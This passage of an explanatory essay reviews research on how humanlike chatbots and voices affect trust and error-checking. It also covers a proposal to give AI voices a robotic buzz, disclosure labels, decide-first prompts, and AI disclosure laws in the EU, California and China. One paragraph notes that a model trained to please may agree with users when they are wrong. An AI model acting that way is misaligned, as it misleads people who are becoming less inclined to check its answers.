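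This is good evidence against the broad claim that making a chatbot more humanlike makes everyone trust it more, but weaker evidence about whether people become less wary. Participants talked about harmless subjects, in text, for a few minutes, with little at stake if the chatbot was wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say the result may not hold for medical or financial advice, for voices or for robots. Entrusting points to a partner is also different from believing what it says. Someone could hold back their points in the game and still accept a made-up fact about cooking without checking it.

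### A humanlike financial adviser

The stakes seem higher in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), in which 1,256 people, most of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a friendly or a mechanical writing style. Using all eight combinations allowed the researchers to test each feature separately.

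The writing style had the largest effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed, raising ratings by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points and the name almost nothing. But none of the combinations significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence (cognitive trust) or in its warmth and goodwill (affective trust).

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that human likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. That conclusion comes from comparing people by how humanlike they thought the chatbot was, whichever version they had seen. Those who found it more humanlike had more trust in its competence (r = 0.39) and goodwill (r = 0.59), and people who trusted its competence thought its advice was less risky. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's design, not people's impressions of it, so some people might have rated the chatbot more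 humanlike because they already liked it.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect of design on trust. The most humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher for human likeness than the most machine-like one. If the correlation between human likeness and cognitive trust were entirely causal, this difference would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points. Groups of about 157 people are too small to detect such an effect reliably. The results therefore suggest that these cosmetic changes do little on average, but they do not rule out that the changes make people slightly less wary.

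Overall, people who found the chatbot more humanlike thought its advice slightly riskier (r = 0.10), but the pattern depended on how much they thought they knew about finance. Among those with little knowledge, human likeness had no significant direct link to perceived risk, only an indirect link to lower perceived risk through trust in the chatbot's competence. Among those with more knowledge, this indirect link was weaker and the direct link to higher perceived risk was stronger. If comfortable design does make some people less careful, novices are probably the most affected, and they are also the least able to spot a bad recommendation. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and none had to decide whether to invest.

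*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, gives another reason not to treat liking as a measure of trust. It combined results from 146 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans who perform equally well. People liked the agents less and thought them less competent, yet relied on them about as much. The evidence of no difference was strong for people's behaviour but unclear for the trust they reported.

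### Growing used to a machine

Most of these experiments last for a single meeting, but a person may use the same assistant every day for years. Unease could fade in that time even if the design never changed, and this might affect how carefully people check the assistant more than any face or voice does.

In *Robot’s Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, people who had never met the robot Pepper trusted robots more after one interaction with it. It made no difference whether Pepper explained its behaviour by talking to itself aloud. The task carried no risk, and the researchers suspect that the novelty of the meeting outweighed the difference between the two versions. A pleasant experience alone may therefore raise people's confidence in a machine before they have much evidence that it is reliable.

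Topoglu and colleagues' experiment shows that visible errors can quickly undo trust built through familiarity. Participants had two good sessions with the robot Pepper, but their trust fell sharply when it made obvious errors in the third. In this case, familiarity did not stop them from noticing the failures.

Someone who finds out each time an assistant is wrong can learn how far to trust it, and their comfort may then be justified. But when errors are hard to see, people may mistake an absence of complaints for a good record. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say longer studies are needed to find out whether repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the effects of humanlike design.

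### The missing experiment

Trust, engagement and error-catching are separate outcomes. Trust is how far people are willing to rely on a machine, engagement is how much they use it or talk to it, and error-catching is whether they notice when it is wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that engagement could rise while trust stayed the same. In the scavenger hunt, people trusted the rude robot less but talked more. The dispute over removing unease depends mostly on error-catching, which these studies measured least.

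*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) comes closest to the right design. Participants first searched for coded symbols with a robot and then solved visual puzzles with its help. The researchers warned them that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes. For each puzzle, participants waited for the robot's recommendation before answering. Because each puzzle has a correct answer, researchers can count how often people follow bad advice. The paper's conclusion is in its subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". But attentiveness concerns how a robot treats its partner, and an attentive robot could still be eerie.

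Researchers could test this directly by giving people an assistant whose answers are sometimes wrong, with some errors plausible enough to miss. Everyone would hear the same answers in one of three randomly assigned voices: an eerie near-human voice, a natural human voice, or a pleasant voice that was obviously artificial. The researchers would confirm that the first voice felt eerier than the others and that all three were equally easy to understand. Participants could check any answer against a reliable source, which would take a little time, and could stop using the assistant whenever they liked.

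Suppose the assistant offers 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a check always reveals an error. These invented results show why the researchers would need to record more than the number of errors people accept:

| How people respond | Answers used | Wrong answers checked | Right answers checked | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ease, with occasional checks | 100 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 16 |
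| Uneasy, and check everything more often | 100 | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 12 |
| Uneasy, and read each answer more critically | 100 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 8 |
| Uneasy, and give up halfway | 50 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 8 |

People who read more critically and people who give up halfway both accept eight wrong answers. But the critical readers still benefit from all 80 right answers, while those who give up lose 40 of them and are no better at recognising an error. In a study that counted only accepted errors, unease would appear to have protected both groups equally.

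The warning view predicts the second or third row for the eerie voice, and the error view predicts the fourth row or no difference from the first. Testing the obviously artificial voice would show whether a stylised voice can keep people as careful as an eerie one without making them uncomfortable. If it can, there would be little reason to keep the eeriness.

Using the same answers for every voice also matters because training a chatbot to be warm could change its answers as well as how users respond to them. A model trained to please people may become more likely to agree with them when they are wrong. Its users might then face more errors just as they became less inclined to look for them. Researchers could measure both effects by first comparing the accuracy of the warm and neutral models, then testing how people check each one when both give identical answers.

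The experiment would need to run for several weeks, with only some participants learning about the assistant's mistakes. If the eerie voice made people check more on the first day but not in the third week, it would be of little use in an assistant they talk to every day, though it might still help with an unfamiliar caller they hear only once.

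## Whether labels, robotic voices and laws can warn people instead

An eerie voice no longer warns people once its maker fixes the audible flaws. But a company could keep a deliberate signal the same however lifelike its machines became.

BorisTheBrave's "uncanny moat" relied partly on giving spoken assistants obviously robotic voices. In 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan described a simple way to produce them.

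### A buzz in every artificial voice

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, an audio effect that made actors sound like robots in the mid-twentieth century. The best-known example is the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan argue that an ordinary label would not be enough, because the signal has to work in any language and in a clip as short as one second, so it must be part of the sound itself.

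The method has three steps:

1. An AI system generates speech as usual, with no limit on its fluency or vocabulary.
2. Software multiplies the sound wave by a steady low tone of between 30 and 80 Hz (cycles per second).
3. The company sets the strength of the effect to at least 20%.

The proposal gives no formula and leaves the exact settings for the industry to test. A simple version with a 30 Hz tone and a strength of 20% would be:

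output = voice × (1 + 0.2 × cos(2π × 30t)), where t is the time in seconds

The voice then swells and fades 30 times a second, between 80% and 120% of its normal amplitude. Speech is a mixture of many frequencies, and multiplying two waves creates new ones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. A component at 200 Hz, roughly the pitch of a woman's voice, becomes:

cos(2π × 200t) + 0.1 × cos(2π × 170t) + 0.1 × cos(2π × 230t)

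A human voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has most of its energy at multiples of 200 Hz. In the altered voice, the 200 Hz component keeps its full strength, and new components appear at 170 and 230 Hz, each a tenth as strong. The overtones at 400 and 600 Hz also produce new components, at 370, 430, 570 and 630 Hz. Because these extra frequencies are not multiples of 200 Hz, they sound like a mechanical buzz.

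The words should stay clear because listeners recognise vowels by broad peaks in the sound's spectrum, usually hundreds of hertz apart, and syllables by changes in loudness that happen a few times a second. Adding weak tones 30 Hz from the original ones barely moves the peaks, and a flutter of 30 times a second is too fast to confuse with syllables.

Schneier and Raghavan say that the effect does not make speech harder to understand and that people everywhere will hear it as robotic. They support this with sample clips, not listening tests. The clips use strengths of 25% and 40%, so listeners cannot use them to judge the proposed minimum. People associate the sound with robots because of old films and television. A child who has never heard a Dalek would have to learn the association, which is probably easy if every voice assistant at home uses the effect.

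### Why swindlers can ignore it

Schneier and Raghavan's proposal does not depend on criminals using the robotic voice effect. They expect that scammers will "find a way no matter what", but think that most artificial speech will come from large companies' popular services. Their main aim is for people to know when they are talking to a machine whose agenda someone else has set, which can include an honest company's automated sales agent.

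Still, a signal that only honest companies use could mislead people about callers who don't use it. In the invented example, 100 of 10,000 calls come from impostors. If 3,900 of the honest calls come from machines, all of which buzz, and no impostor buzzes, then the other 6,100 calls include all 100 impostors. The chance that a caller without a buzz is an impostor rises from 1% to 1.6%, while listeners have learned to assume that such a caller is human.

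In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting written warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

The result is better if the buzz is built into the tools that swindlers use. Suppose half of the impostors rely on commercial services that add it. Then only 50 of the 6,050 callers without a buzz are impostors, or 0.8%. The buzz would expose any of the other 50 who pretended to be someone's daughter, because a real daughter's voice would not have it. Müller and Choong found that people were worst at catching voices from commercial services, so the buzz would mark some of the fakes that people are most likely to miss.

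But a swindler can switch to software without the effect or try to remove it. The simple version above multiplies the voice by a number that varies between 0.8 and 1.2. Anyone who works out the tone's frequency, strength and timing can divide by the same number to recover the original voice.

### People who speak through a machine

The proposal asks companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form" to add the effect. Taken literally, that includes devices for people who cannot use their own voices. Adding the effect to these devices would make strangers even more likely to hang up on the people who use them.

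An exemption for people who speak through a device would be hard to define. A rule could require the buzz only when a machine chooses the words. That would exempt someone ordering a prescription through a speaking device, but also a swindler who types a script into a voice clone. Suppliers could instead exempt individual users after checking that they need the device. People with speech disabilities would then have to prove their need before they could sound like everyone else, though only once, not on every call.

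### What people do once they know

A label or a spoken notice is simpler than a new kind of voice. Researchers have tested labels and notices, and the effects they find depend a great deal on what they measure.

Disclosure has its largest effect on purchases. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which a financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. A voice chatbot that did not say it was a chatbot sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

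The notice changed what people did, but there is little sign that it made them examine the offer. They seem to have wanted to get off the phone. The notice therefore helped them if the offer was bad and hurt them if it was good. The experiment also gives companies a strong financial reason not to disclose anything unless the law requires it.

Labels can also make people cooperate less with a machine that deserves cooperation. In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had almost 700 people play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that posed as humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot, and their bias persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

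In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI for a task. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Disclosure is therefore the better choice for anyone likely to be found out, but someone who expects to go undetected has a reason to keep quiet.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some people read that an AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference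 to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

This may be reasonable, because an argument is no less sound when a machine has written it, and readers could judge these messages on their content. The other party's identity matters much more to a customer deciding whether to buy from a stranger, or to a player deciding whether to cooperate. But the result also suggests that a label may not make readers more critical. Someone spreading misleading arguments in bulk could label every one, and the arguments might be just as persuasive.

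The sales and cooperation experiments also predate ChatGPT. People who now talk to chatbots every day may react less strongly, and Luo and colleagues found that customers with more experience of AI minded the disclosure less.

A label also does little to weaken the impression that a machine has a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this impression linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing a face in a cloud. They argue that people may still respond as if a speaker understood them even when they know it is a computer. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, describe older research in which people applied social rules to machines they knew were not human. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey, most people rated a chatbot as at least somewhat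 conscious although they all knew it was an AI.

### Making people decide first

A different kind of signal ignores what the machine is and targets scrutiny directly. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested what they called cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt people before they can simply accept an answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one, helped by an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers tried three ways of interrupting them:

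- Participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- The suggestion appeared only after a delay.
- The suggestion appeared only if participants clicked to ask for it.

People still accepted some of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs, but fewer than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, which is a problem for a company that chooses its designs by how much users like them. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

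Later experiments support the idea but show that it can have a drawback. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not clearly make them better at telling good advice from bad. But it took them no longer, so the usual objection that it wastes time may be weaker than it seems.

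These prompts suit questions that users can try to answer themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease may have no first answer to give. The nearest equivalent for phone impostors is a rule people set before any call comes, such as never sending money without calling back.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest duty to disclose. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives customer service chatbots as an example. Article 50 also covers deepfakes and other synthetic content, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a voluntary code of practice on marking such content now exists.

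The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July moved the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* adds that AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, has until August 2028, but describes the transparency duties as "largely untouched".

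Because of the exception for obvious cases, this duty takes effect as unease fades. A crude telephone robot may need no notice because nobody would take it for a person. As the voice improves, it loses the flaws that made callers uneasy, and the company has to tell them they are talking to a machine.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies a similar test to a narrower group of machines. The operator of a companion chatbot must give clear notice that it is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was. The law leaves out bots used only for customer service, most video game characters, and voice assistants that do not form a lasting relationship with the user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

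The same law requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law replacing this part. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the new law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the general notice but deletes the duties for known minors. New duties towards children begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. For the next six months, the state would require no regular reminders for children.

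The new duties go well beyond labels. Operators will have to give children repeated notices that they are talking to an AI, in language a child can understand. By default, a child will get no more than an hour in one session and two hours in a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
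- claiming a special understanding of the child
- flattering the child excessively

This is close to the matching view's remedy for companions, which is to remove lines that imply feelings. A chatbot could probably still tell a child that experts are unsure whether AI systems can be conscious, since that doesn't claim that the chatbot is conscious.

China also regulates companions separately. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, work assistants and education among the exclusions. Providers must make clear that users are not talking to a real person. If a user shows signs of dependence, providers must add pop-up reminders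 that the content comes from an AI, and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. They may not design a service to replace real social contact, or offer minors a virtual partner or family member.

The fines are small, from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$30,000) unless another law sets a different penalty, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. California's new law allows up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional violation, so a large company could owe far more there.

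China has also had a rule on artificial voices since September 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, companies can label synthetic audio with either a spoken statement that AI generated it or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The label can come at the beginning, middle or end of the audio. For voice assistants and automated customer service, "beginning" and "end" refer to each round of the conversation.

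This rhythm is the closest requirement in force to Schneier and Raghavan's proposal. They wanted a continuous signal because a listener who joins late or hears a trimmed clip can miss a rhythm that plays once. But the rhythm doesn't change the voice, so the speech sounds as natural as before.

### Four ways to warn people

Labels, altered voices and prompts each do something that unease does badly, but they have weaknesses of their own:

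| | Who is covered | Can bad actors avoid it? | Do people stop noticing it? | Who is wrongly burdened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Users of services that obey the law, with many exclusions | Yes, by leaving the label off | Probably, if it always looks the same | Honest people and companies whose work is good |
| Altered voices | Listeners to companies that adopt the effect | Yes, with other software or by removing it | Perhaps, though it lasts as long as the speech | People who speak through devices |
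| Prompts to decide first | Users of tools that include them | Yes, a dishonest maker can leave them out | Unknown, but people could start to enter any answer | People in a hurry, and those who get good advice and reject it |
| Unease | Anyone who meets a flawed imitation | Yes, with a better imitation | Probably, as such machines become familiar | People with unusual faces, voices or manners |

The one real advantage of unease is that it works without anyone's cooperation. A swindler would never add a label or a robotic buzz to his voice clone, but a poor clone makes listeners uneasy whether he wants it to or not. This advantage shrinks as voice-cloning software improves.

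People pay less attention to labels the more often they see them, a problem that supporters of labels usually understate. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling with further viewings. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. A reminder that pops up in the same words every two or three hours will probably lose people's attention too, but California's requirement that children should be able to notice and understand disclosures at least gives companies a reason to test them.

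People could stop noticing the buzz as well, but that may matter less. Someone who no longer notices a friend's accent can still say where the friend comes from. Similarly, a listener who is used to the buzz could still use it to tell a machine from a person, if they thought to ask. But the buzz would no longer make them ask. A prompt is better suited to that because it stops people at the moment of decision.

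The burdens also differ in kind. A chatbot company that loses sales after an honest notice can improve its product or explain it better. Someone who needs a speaking device cannot stop using it, and someone with an unusual voice cannot easily change it, so neither can reasonably be expected to bear the burden of warning everyone else.

None of these four measures reliably stops a scammer who has good software and ignores the law. Calling back on a known number still works, because it does not depend on how the caller sounds.
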